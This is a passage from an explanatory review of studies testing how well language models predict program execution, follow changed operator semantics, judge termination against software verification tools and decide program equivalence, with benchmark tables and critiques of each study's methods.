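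A model that answers correctly may have simulated the loop, derived this formula or recognised the contest problem. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy does not show which strategy the model used. A model could also guess the formula from the first few pairs without checking that the pattern continues. The guess would work for this string, but could fail if one digit near the end were different.

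| Setting | Short run, output | Longer run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
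| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made the largest difference, raising accuracy over all four tasks by 33.1 percentage points for Qwen, 49.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.2 for DeepSeek. This agrees with the theory that transformers need written steps for long chains of dependent computation. However, each provider defines its reasoning settings differently, and the researchers could not compare how much computation those settings used.

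The short runs alone would make the models look closer than they are. With high reasoning, Qwen is 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on short runs but 49 points behind on states inside a loop.

Chen and colleagues also compared answers about the same Python program on its two inputs. Of 2,397 pairs of answers, 528 were right only for the shorter run and 147 were right only for the longer one. High-reasoning settings accounted for 339 of the 528 but only 26 of the 147. Most of the 147 therefore came from settings with little or no reasoning, possibly because some of those models' correct answers were lucky guesses.

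The models failed almost every task on the NetworkX routine, which finds a minimum-cost flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 tasks right and none of the 60 about intermediate states. The other six settings produced no correct answers. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but good results on contest programs do not carry over to all the code that developers use.

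### What could explain the drop

The design cannot establish that accuracy falls on longer runs because they have more steps in which to make a mistake. Changing the input can also send the program down other branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the task, the model setting and the size of the program state, doubling the length of the trace was associated with an estimated 5% increase in the odds of an error, with a 95% interval from a 1% decrease to an 11% increase.

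The questions about program state also differ from the output questions because the researchers added code for the checkpoint and required the model to return several values in a fixed format. In the NAND example, the state after the loop includes two other variables besides the final total, 251502, so a model could predict the output correctly and still fail the state task. The lower state scores therefore don't show that models produce right outputs from wrong intermediate states.

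Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between models' errors and *cyclomatic complexity*, a common measure of how many separate paths branches and loops create in a program. A developer could not use this measure to pick out the programs for which a model's answer is safe to trust.

In a small pilot, the researchers tested whether giving the model a rule about the loop helps. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol about 12 difficult programs, three times each, with and without a recurrence or similar rule that they had verified against the code. When the model gave only the output, the rule raised its score from 24 to 26 out of 36. When it also had to explain its answer, the score stayed at 24. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value. A model that finds a useful loop invariant may therefore still apply it incorrectly.

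In the main study, each model answered each question once, so the results do not show whether a model would give the same answer again. This matters to anyone relying on a single answer. The programs and algorithms are also public, so models may have seen many of them in training, even if the inputs were new. Tests that alter a program's wording or the rules of its language can reduce this problem. Models released since GPT-5.6 Sol may score higher.

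### When the model can run the code

Outside such tests, a model can often run the program in an interpreter, which is usually the better method for a complete program and a single input. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Codoku* that GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each in less than five minutes, when it worked as an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as a Python interpreter. In 800 of the tasks, the model had to find an input that gives a certain output.

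Running a program does not settle whether it meets its specification or always terminates. Meta's team tested the Code World Model separately on termination. Some programs cannot be run because part of the code is missing or a dependency is unavailable.

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that predicting a program's behaviour on given inputs is only half of understanding execution. In their benchmark, a model must also work backwards from a specified behaviour, finding how to change an input so that the program produces it. An interpreter can confirm that an input works only after someone or something has proposed it.

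Li, Sun and colleagues built puzzles of this kind from incomplete programs. In their smallest example, the blanks stand for missing variables, constants and an operator:

```
def codoku(a, b):
    c = -___
    if (___ ___ ___) == -10:
        ___ += ___
    else:
        ___ += ___
    return a + 2 * b + c
```

The available constants are one 500 and two 0s. The call `codoku(10, 20)` must take the first branch and return 1050. Unchanged, a + 2b is 50, so the completed program has to add 1,000. The 500 can do this only if the first branch adds it to b, which is counted twice. The other two constants must then be 0, which makes c equal to 0. The condition can be a − b or c − a, since both give −10, and the variable in the unused branch can be any of the three. This leaves six solutions among the 16,200 ways to fill the blanks.

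The actual puzzles are much larger. An agent could try out completed programs, ask a checker whether a solution was valid and write its own search scripts. It was limited to one hour, $15 and 128 requests to the model. Claude Opus 5 solved 77% of the small puzzles, which average 39 lines, and 50% of the large ones, which average 133 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67% and 54%. Three open-weight models solved between 11% and 22% of the large puzzles. Many attempts ran out of time, money or requests, but doubling all three limits let GPT-5.6 Sol solve only eight more large puzzles.

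Li, Sun and colleagues argue that tools cannot substitute for reasoning about the program here, but their own records suggest that tools can do part of that reasoning. In up to 15% of successful runs, depending on the model and puzzle size, the agent passed constraints to an SMT solver, a conventional program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. The scores therefore measure what a model and its tools can do together. The checker runs each solution only on the inputs listed in the puzzle, an average of nine for large puzzles, so an accepted program may behave differently from the original on any other input.

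## Tests that change a program's rules or wording

A model can predict a program's output correctly by following the code or by recognising a familiar program. Researchers edit tests to find out which it did. Some tests change what a symbol means and give the model the new rule, so a model that follows the stated rules should change its answer. Others reword a program without changing its behaviour, and the answer should stay the same.

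Operators also change meaning in everyday programming, because many languages let programmers redefine them. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a Python class whose "+" subtracts, so `X(10) + X(3)` holds 7.

### One program under two sets of rules

The PLSemanticsBench benchmark uses a small C-like language with integer variables, assignments, if-else statements and while loops, but no functions or arrays. Most prompts contain a program and the language's complete semantics, written in one of two styles. The small-step version has 78 rules. The version for the K framework, a tool that turns a written semantics into a working interpreter, has 36 because each rule covers a larger step.

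The researchers changed the semantics in two ways. In the *swapped* version, operators trade meanings in pairs: + with −, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == with !=, and "and" with "or". In the *invented-symbol* version, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace every operator and keyword. The rules for addition show what a swap looks like:

```
small-step, standard:   if v3 = v1 + v2, then ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → ⟨v3, σ⟩
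small-step, swapped:    if v3 = v1 + v2, then ⟨v1 - v2, σ⟩ → ⟨v3, σ⟩

K, standard:            I1 + I2  =>  I1 +Int I2
K, swapped:             I1 - I2  =>  I1 +Int I2
```

Here is a shortened version of a program that Thimmaiah and colleagues use as an illustration, next to the same program with its operators exchanged:

```
Program A                    Program B
n = 1;                       n = 1;
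while (n < 5) {              while (n > 5) {
    n = (n + 1);                 n = (n - 1);
};                           };
```

Under standard rules, program A counts up to 5. Program B never enters its loop, because 1 is not greater than 5. Under swapped rules, program B's loop runs while n is less than 5, and its "−" adds, so n goes through 2, 3 and 4 and ends at 5.

| Final value of n | Standard rules | Swapped rules |
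|---|---|---|
| Program A | 5 | 1 |
| Program B | 1 | 5 |

The prompt template suggests that the researchers swapped the operators in the programs as well as in the rules, although elsewhere they describe the program text as unchanged. If they swapped both, a model would see program B with the swapped rules, and the computation would be the same as in the original, with only the notation changed. A model that ignored the rules and read the symbols as usual would answer 1.

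Before the main tests, the researchers checked whether the models could read the notation. When given a rule and five descriptions, or a description and five rules, most models nearly always picked the right match, even when the symbols had changed.

### Final states under changed rules

The programs come from three sources. The researchers adapted 162 by hand from solutions to programming problems and gave the variables random names. A language model translated another 165 from contest solutions in C++. A *fuzzer*, a tool that writes random but valid programs, produced 165 more. The median program has 19 lines in the first group, 106 in the second and 794 in the third.

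In the main task, a model had to give the final value of every variable, and a single wrong value made the answer wrong. These are the percentages correct for the human-written programs:

| Model | Standard, small-step | Swapped, small-step | Swapped, K | Invented, small-step | Invented, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 24 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 65 | 3 | 2 | 27 | 38 |
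| Llama-3.3 70B, chain of thought | 77 | 2 | 3 | 48 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 21 | 77 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 71 | 86 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 41 | 95 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 79 | 99 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 94 |

The other four of the eleven models got between 2% and 8% with swapped operators. The abstract gives a top accuracy of 90% under standard rules and losses of up to 40 to 60 points, but in the paper's results several models reached 99% or 100%, and DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 92 points.

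The high scores under standard rules are not evidence that the models used those rules. GPT-5-mini also got 100% when the prompt contained no rules, presumably because the language looks like C. Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly, did worse with the K rules (29%) than with no rules (50%).

Chain of thought raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 24% to 65% under standard rules, but with swapped operators the model scored 6% without it and 3% with it. Writing out the steps doesn't help if the model misreads the operator in each one.

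Whether a model could override its habits seemed to depend partly on the format of the rules. QwQ got 7% of the swapped programs right with small-step rules and 71% with K rules. One possible reason is that the swapped small-step rule uses "+" for ordinary addition and "−" for the program's addition in the same line, whereas K writes ordinary addition as `+Int`. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, so this can't be the whole explanation.

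Longer programs made every condition harder. In this table, each cell gives the percentages for standard rules, swapped operators and invented symbols, in that order, all with small-step rules:

| Model | Human-written | Translated | Randomly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 7 / 86 | 82 / 4 / 63 | 15 / 0 / 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 79 / 99 | 95 / 65 / 90 | 55 / 17 / 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 87 / 93 | 69 / 39 / 47 |

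The generated programs are much longer than the translated ones, but their median run is only slightly longer, at 190 steps compared with 180. GPT-5-mini still fell from 95% to 55% under standard rules, so long, deeply nested text seems to be an obstacle even when little of it runs. Using regression, Thimmaiah and colleagues found that the best predictor of failure was usually the number of executed assignments in generated programs and the depth of nested loops in human-written ones. Such measures tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

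The all-or-nothing scoring also makes these results look worse than partial credit would. Under standard small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every variable right in 69% of the generated programs, but on average it got 95% of a program's variables right.

### Single rules and whole traces

In a second task, the model must identify which rules apply to a single statement. For `n = (n + 1)` when n is 2, the K answer is rules 1, 3 and 21, which look up n, add and store the result. The researchers replaced loop bodies with a halt command so that the model would not have to track a changing state.

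Swapped operators lowered scores less here. With K rules, the largest loss was 28 points, for o3-mini. With small-step rules, changes ranged from −9 to +7 points, and several scores did not change. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that old associations interfere even when a model chooses a single rule, but the small-step results barely support this. A model can often find the right rule by looking for the one that contains the symbol, without computing anything.

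The third task requires the complete execution trace, with every rule and every intermediate state. Seven of the eleven models got no trace right, even for the human-written programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 35% under both kinds of changed small-step rules and 32% under the standard ones, so the changed rules don't explain its low score. The median trace has 20 steps, and a model that made independent errors in 5% of steps would get about 64% of traces of that length wrong.

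### Programs that stop with an error

A model can fail a trace because it does not follow the rules, or because it follows them but makes one mistake. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses a test, PrEx, that does not require long answers. The model only has to state whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule the program violates.

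They started from 491 of the PLSemanticsBench programs and made five faulty versions of each, for a total of 2,946 programs. Their example is a short program that sets a to 3045 and b to 1078 and adds them:

| Error | Change to the program |
|---|---|
| `break` outside a loop | insert `break;` |
| `continue` outside a loop | insert `continue;` |
| Division by zero | `a = (3045 / 0);` |
| Remainder after division by zero | `ans = 0; a = (3045 % ans);` |
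| Undeclared variable | `ans = (y + b);` |

The researchers tested nine open models from the Ministral 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Random guessing gets 16% to 18%. The cells again give percentages for standard rules, swapped operators and invented symbols with small-step rules:

| Model | Human-written | Translated | Randomly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
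| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 / 71 / 88 | 97 / 70 / 83 | 90 / 57 / 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B, chain of thought | 99 / 78 / 89 | 88 / 71 / 68 | 76 / 51 / 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, chain of thought | 97 / 78 / 68 | 95 / 77 / 49 | 77 / 44 / 29 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 87 / 78 / 45 | 76 / 68 / 32 | 71 / 31 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, direct answer | 23 / 28 / 18 | 21 / 23 / 18 | 20 / 20 / 19 |

With swapped operators, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 3% of final states right but 71% of PrEx verdicts. The higher score is less encouraging than it looks, because the swap affects few of the errors in PrEx. A misplaced `break` or an undeclared variable is an error whatever "+" means, and the swap leaves the remainder operator, %, unchanged. Only division by zero looks different. It appears as `3045 * 0`, which anyone reading by habit would take for a harmless multiplication.

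A model that missed all the swapped divisions by zero and got everything else right would score 83%. No model scored more than 81% with swapped operators on any set of programs. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under swapped rules. Most of the best models' mistakes on the shorter programs may therefore have involved division by zero, the only error that tests whether a model follows the new rules.

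Invented symbols were harder than swapped operators for most models, the opposite of the result for final states. On human-written programs, the median loss was 32 points for invented symbols and 19 for swapped operators. The choice of errors is consistent with this, because invented symbols hide `break` and `continue`, and scores fell most on errors involving those keywords.

The three strongest models' mistakes on human-written programs were mainly *false successes*, where the model accepts a faulty program, which is the more dangerous kind of error for verification. Some of the other mistakes were minor. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly found a remainder by zero in a five-line program but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, and the scoring counted this as wrong.

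The scores for the generated programs may be unreliable because the researchers took the correct answers from the procedure that inserted the errors. If the procedure put an error in a branch that never runs, the program would succeed but be labelled faulty. Much of the code in these programs never runs, so such mislabelling could affect the scores unless the procedure avoids those branches.

### Habit, length, tokens or difficulty

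Thimmaiah and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to associations from pretraining. In nearly all training code, "+" means addition, so treating it as addition is a shortcut that fails only when someone redefines the symbol.

The best evidence for this is the comparison between swapped operators, which give familiar symbols different meanings, and invented symbols, which the model has hardly ever seen. Both require the model to look up meanings in the rules, and invented symbols change more of the text because they also replace the keywords. Yet DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 77% of final states right with invented symbols and 3% with swapped operators.

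Prompt length can't explain the losses from swapping, because the swapped programs are exactly as long as the originals. The median human-written program has 81 tokens in both versions. With invented symbols it has 142 tokens, because a tokeniser splits rare letters into several pieces.

To test whether this splitting causes the failures, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the rare letters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini reads as single tokens. Accuracy didn't improve: with small-step rules it went from 8.4% to 7.0% for direct answers and from 21.8% to 19.3% with chain of thought, and the K results were similar. They tested only this model, whose accuracy on direct answers was already close to zero. The chain-of-thought baselines are also lower than in the main results (21.8% instead of 27% for small-step rules). But PrEx uses single-token symbols throughout, and its models still lost a lot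 of accuracy, so tokenisation is unlikely to be the main cause.

It is harder to rule out that the changed rules are simply difficult to apply. A person who had to treat every "+" as "−" for an hour would make mistakes too, even if they understood the rule perfectly. On the randomly generated programs, GPT-5-mini scored almost as low with invented symbols (23%) as with swapped operators (17%), so the habit of reading operators in the usual way explains little of its drop in score there.

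Accuracy alone shows that a model failed to follow the new rules, but not what it did instead. Counting how many wrong answers match the result under the usual meanings, such as 1 for program B, would test more directly whether the model relied on habit. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of check to confirm the successor shortcut in their small networks.

Not all large models show this failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on short programs in every condition. All eleven models in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better on the long programs too.

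### Rewrites that leave behaviour unchanged

The opposite kind of test keeps the rules and rewords the program. Orvalho (2026), in *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs*, presents experiments with Marta Kwiatkowska on eight models. One of their programs is this function:

```
def minPossibleSum(n, target):
    i = 1
    arr = {1}
    while len(arr) < n:
        i += 1
        if target - i not in arr:
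            arr.add(i)
    return sum(arr)
```

If n and target are both 1, the set already has enough elements, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder's output had the loop running once and gave 3 as the result. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 also failed on the function after the researchers renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, which doesn't change the function's behaviour.

The researchers applied five kinds of rewrite to 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench and to the CRUXEval functions. These are the percentages of outputs that four of the models predicted correctly on LiveCodeBench:

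| Version of the program | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 | Qwen3-Coder | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 38.6 |
| Variables renamed to random strings | 98.5 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |
| Comparisons mirrored (`0 == n % 2`) | 81.0 | 76.0 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| If and else branches exchanged | 78.3 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 30.1 |
| `for` loops turned into `while` loops | 72.4 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 34.4 |
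| Last iteration moved out of the loop | 29.0 | 29.6 | 15.4 | 9.4 |

The large drop in the last row is suspiciously uniform. All eight models, strong and weak, kept between about a quarter and a third of their original score on both benchmarks. One possible explanation is that many programs have no loop of the right form, and the researchers counted a program they could not rewrite as a failure. The scores for mirrored comparisons, exchanged branches and converted loops could have the same problem to a lesser degree. If so, the table overstates how much these rewrites confuse the models.

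Renaming variables is the safest comparison because nearly every program has one to rename. Seven of the eight models did slightly or considerably better with random names on both benchmarks. The eighth, Gemini-3, did worse, falling from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench. The experiments had a 90-second time limit, which may have affected a model that reasons at length.

The human-written programs in PLSemanticsBench also have random variable names, and the best models got 99% or 100% of them right under standard rules. Names may matter more in other tasks. Marinov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which nonsense or misleading names made CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, considerably worse at analysing code.

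A correct answer can also come with a wrong explanation. Suppose a model makes Qwen2.5-Coder's mistake about `minPossibleSum`, but with target set to 3. It would trace one pass of the loop with i at 2, add nothing because 3 − 2 is already in the set, and answer 1. The answer is correct, although the loop never runs.

In Orvalho's study, experts read the explanations behind the models' correct answers on the original LiveCodeBench programs. They judged the reasoning flawed in 55.1% of Llama3's correct answers, 50.0% of Mistral's and 44.7% of CodeGemma's, but only 3.0% of Qwen3-Coder's and 0.2% of GPT-5.2's and Gemini-3's. However, GPT-5.2 gave 8.6% of its correct answers only after the researchers told it that an earlier answer was wrong. Without this, its accuracy would have been about 89% instead of 97.5%, and a user who doesn't already know the output can't give that feedback.

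## Judging termination and equivalence for all inputs

Running a program can check a model's output prediction, but not a claim about all inputs. Take a small loop from a verification benchmark, in which i may start as any integer:

```
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5)
        i = i + 1;
}
```

The loop stops if i starts at 100, 0 or −4. If i starts at −6, the loop raises it to −5 and then runs forever without changing anything. A tester who tries only the first three values misses the problem, and one who tries −6 sees only that the program has not finished yet. By contrast, a single input that gives different results proves that two programs are not equivalent.

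### A first test with a time limit

*CWM* reports that Meta's team tested the Code World Model's ability to judge termination on 230 small Python programs, half of which terminate on every input. Llama-3-70B translated them from C programs already known to terminate on every input or not, and the team checked by hand that the answers still held. For each program, a model had to either state that the program always terminates or give an input on which it runs for ever. The scorer accepted the input if the program was one of the non-terminating ones and was still running on that input after five seconds.

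Counting any run that exceeds the time limit as endless can only err in the model's favour. A correct answer is never rejected, because an endless run always exceeds the limit. But if a program runs forever on 7 and halts after a minute on 8, a model that names 8 gets undeserved credit when the limit is under a minute.

The Code World Model scored 37% and Qwen3-32B 49% when they answered directly, while calling every program terminating would score 50%. With reasoning, both models reached about 94%. The team had expected termination to be hard and warned against reading too much into the result, because the programs are short, self-contained and evenly split between terminating and non-terminating. The team estimates that real software typically has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every endless one. A model that was right 94% of the time about both kinds would raise about 60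 false alarms for every thousand terminating loops, when there might be only one endless loop to find.

### Language models against verification tools

A harder test comes from the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual comparison of tools that prove or refute properties of code. The 2025 edition evaluated 62 verification tools (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*). Termination was one of the six properties for its C programs.

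*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B on the competition's 2,328 termination tasks, with GPT-4o as a baseline without reasoning. About 65.6% of the programs terminate on every input. The programs average 6,080 tokens, and the longest has nearly 97,000. Every model got the same prompt and could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness, which a separate tool checked.

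The researchers used the competition's scoring:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly claims termination | +2 |
| Correctly claims non-termination, valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly claims non-termination, invalid witness | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrongly claims non-termination | −16 |
| Wrongly claims termination | −32 |

The heaviest penalty is for calling an endless program safe. If p is the probability that a claim of termination is right, making the claim beats abstaining only when

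```
2p − 32(1 − p) > 0,   so   p > 32/34 ≈ 94.1%
```

For non-termination the threshold is 16/17, also 94.1%, but only if every correct answer comes with a valid witness. If only 41% do, the threshold rises to about 97.5%. Calling every program terminating would be right 65.6% of the time but would lose more than 22,000 points before any weighting.

### Abstaining unless ten answers agree

Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers per program and scored the models in two ways. The first score uses a single random answer. For the second, they drew ten of the 20 answers, ignored any that said "unknown", and accepted a verdict only if the rest agreed. Otherwise the result was "unknown". They repeated the draws 100 times and averaged the scores.

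| Model | Score, single answer | Score, unanimous vote | Programs without a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The three best tools in the competition scored 3,685 (PROTON), 3,334 (UAutomizer) and 2,219 (AProVE), out of a possible 4,079. With the vote, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third. With single answers, both would have scored below UAutomizer, and GPT-4o scores far below a program that always abstains.

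An example shows why the vote helps so much. If a program can run for ever and a model recognises this in nine samples out of ten, always with a valid witness, a single answer earns 0.9 − 3.2 = −2.3 points on average. Ten independent samples are all right about 35% of the time and almost never all wrong, so the vote earns about +0.35.

The vote removes only errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model makes the same error about a program every time, all ten answers agree and the full penalty applies. Qwen3-32B's rise from 225 to 2,895 suggests that most of its heavily penalized errors varied between samples.

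The ranking is fragile because the score gives four categories of program equal weight, although one has only 34 programs and another has 1,820. By the paper's formula, one false claim of termination in the smallest category lowers the score by about 548 points, while GPT-5 is 165 points behind PROTON and 186 ahead of UAutomizer. The conditions also differed, since the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per task, the vote needs ten model answers, and none of the models was an official entrant.

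### Right verdicts without valid witnesses

Sultan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's non-termination answers that are right) with recall (the share of non-terminating programs that it finds). For non-termination, GPT-5 scored 0.97 with single answers and 0.96 with the vote. Claude's score fell from 0.96 to 0.89 with the vote because of abstentions, which count as errors in F1.

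Far fewer of these answers came with evidence that survived checking:

| Model | F1, non-termination, single answer | Correct non-termination answers with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| Code World Model | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 27.3% |

A witness in this competition is a graph whose nodes represent program states and whose edges represent steps. Each edge is labelled with a line of code and, where needed, an assumption such as i < 0. The graph must contain a cycle that an infinite execution could follow, but it does not have to include the input that leads to the cycle. UAutomizer, which can both produce and check witnesses, tests whether such an execution is possible.

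The Code World Model's attempts at the loop with −5 show how a correct verdict can come with a bad witness. In outline, two of its graphs were:

```
choose i → loop head → i < 0 → i = i + 1   → loop head    rejected
choose i → loop head → i < 0 → end of body → loop head    accepted
```

No execution can follow the first cycle forever, because i would keep growing and soon would no longer be negative. The endless run skips the addition. When asked only for the inputs that cause nontermination, the same model correctly gave i ≤ −5.

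Formatting errors explain little of the gap. GPT-5 made none, Claude made them in about 5% of cases, and the Code World Model made them in about 25%. Most rejected witnesses were well formed and failed validation because of their content.

The validator may have rejected some correct witnesses. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one. GPT-5's unconfirmed witnesses were also for longer programs, averaging 10,356 tokens against 4,874 for the confirmed ones, and long programs are harder for a validator as well as for the model. The 41% is therefore a lower bound on how often the model described a real infinite execution, although an unconfirmed witness is no more useful than none to someone who has to rely on the answer.

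A larger gap in the scoring is that a correct claim of termination earns two points without a certificate, so the models did not have to prove anything for nearly two-thirds of the programs. The tools did not have to prove such claims either, and some do not. Sultan and colleagues describe PROTON, for example, as falling back on "high-confidence termination checks" when it cannot find an endless run.

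### Asking for a condition on the inputs

Since the graph format is complicated, the researchers tried a simpler one in which the model writes a logical condition on the inputs. They call the condition *sound* if the program runs forever on every input that satisfies it, and *complete* if it covers every input on which the program runs forever. An answer counted as correct only if it was both. The SMT solver Z3 checked whether the answer was logically equivalent to a human-written condition.

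Here is one of the test programs in condensed form:

```
while (y > 0) {
    if (x < 0)
        y = ~x;
    else
        y = y - 1;
}
```

The operator `~` flips every bit of x, which gives −x − 1. If x is −4, y becomes 3 and stays there, so the loop never ends. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop stops. The loop therefore runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0, and the Code World Model found this condition. On another loop, it answered i = 0, which is sound but incomplete because every starting value from −5 to 5 leads to 0 and gets stuck there.

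On 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs, three models did somewhat better with conditions than with graphs:

| Model | Condition, first attempt | Graph, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 77% |
| Code World Model | 82% | 75% |

With three attempts, the models found a correct condition for 94% to 96% of the programs and a valid graph for 83%. On 40 further programs whose conditions involve products or squares, Claude got 76.7% right on the first attempt. Most of its wrong conditions covered only some of the bad inputs or did not account for a test before the loop.

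The graph column shows that the models produced valid graphs for these short programs 75% to 80% of the time, far more often than on the full benchmark. The graph format therefore seems to lower the success rate by only seven or eight percentage points, while most of the difficulty comes from longer and harder programs.

A condition is also weaker evidence than an accepted graph. Z3 compared each condition with a reference answer, but a developer with a new program has no such answer and would still have to show that every input satisfying the condition makes the program run forever. This is easy for the loop with −5, since any i ≤ −5 keeps the loop going and leaves i at −5 or below, but larger programs need more work.

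### Where the errors fall

All five models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged 13,492 tokens, about three times the 4,422-token average for those it correctly called terminating. Sultan and colleagues treat length as a stand-in for complexity and do not claim that it causes the errors.

GPT-5's errors were also unevenly spread across types of program. It made almost none on simple loops, arrays and recursion, and failed on only 1.3% of the largest group, which makes up about 26% of the benchmark. It failed on 15% of the seq-mthreaded group (roughly 21 programs), which makes up about 6% of the benchmark, mostly by claiming that a terminating program runs for ever. The group's name suggests that its programs imitate several threads in sequential code, so the result may be weak evidence about true concurrency. A few very small groups had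 even higher failure rates.

Models may have seen these programs in training, because the competition publishes them with the expected answers. Sultan and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely, partly because the models handled a new answer format and often gave invalid witnesses with correct verdicts. The second argument is weaker, because a model that had memorised the published verdicts but not the reasons for them would also give correct verdicts with invalid witnesses.

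### Later competitions

The 2026 competition was larger, with 36,402 verification tasks for C programs. PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE again took the first three places for termination, in the same order (SV-COMP, 2026). Sultan and colleagues finished their study after the entry deadline and suggest that language models could take part in 2027. The two strongest models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

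The organisers have started to address the missing certificates for termination. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) report that a new witness format can express why a program terminates, but that the 2026 competition supported such witnesses only in demonstration mode. The competition also added 17 handwritten non-termination witnesses to test the validators.

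### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

Developers need to know whether two programs are equivalent whenever they tidy up or speed up code that must keep behaving as before. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, with 400 pairs for each of six kinds of change. Half of the pairs are equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

| Change between the two programs | Average length in lines | Mean of 17 models | Best model |
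|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed (Python) | 70 | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Different algorithm (Python) | 82 | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Different algorithm and variables renamed (Python) | 35 | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Instructions rewritten by a superoptimiser (x86-64 assembly) | 14 | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Loops and memory use reorganised (CUDA) | 437 | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Code removed (C) | 541 | 47.9% | 68.8% |

A *superoptimiser* searches for the fastest sequence of instructions that does the same job as a given program. One replaced a loop that counts the ones in a binary number with a single processor instruction, and proved that the two give the same result on every input.

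In the last category, the second program lacks some of the first program's code. The programs are equivalent if that code can never have an effect. To decide, a model may have to work out that two pointers can never hold the same address, so a test for their equality always fails.

Program length is at least as plausible an explanation for the low scores as the large structural changes that Li, Wei and colleagues cite. Removing a useless statement changes a program's structure very little, yet it produced the lowest mean score, and those programs were the longest. The superoptimiser's rewrites are drastic but average only 14 lines, and the best model judged 84.5% of them correctly.

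The errors were also lopsided. On CUDA pairs, o3-mini, the best model overall, recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, while o1-mini recognised 99.0% and 2.5%. The inequivalent CUDA pairs combined unrelated programs, so a model could get nearly all of them right by assuming that code that looks very different behaves differently. That assumption fails when a compiler has thoroughly reorganised a program.

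In one case, the model o3-mini made the opposite mistake, calling two CUDA programs equivalent when they were not. Both programs multiply a matrix by a vector, but the second copies part of the vector into memory that its threads share. This second program needs two barriers at which all threads wait for one another. Without the first, a thread may read the shared memory before the others have filled it, and without the second, a fast thread may overwrite values that a slower one still needs. o3-mini correctly called the original pair equivalent, but it gave the same answer after the researchers removed either barrier. It corrected itself when they hinted that synchronisation was missing. Like the CUDA scores, this is what one would expect from a model that judges by resemblance, though a single case proves little.

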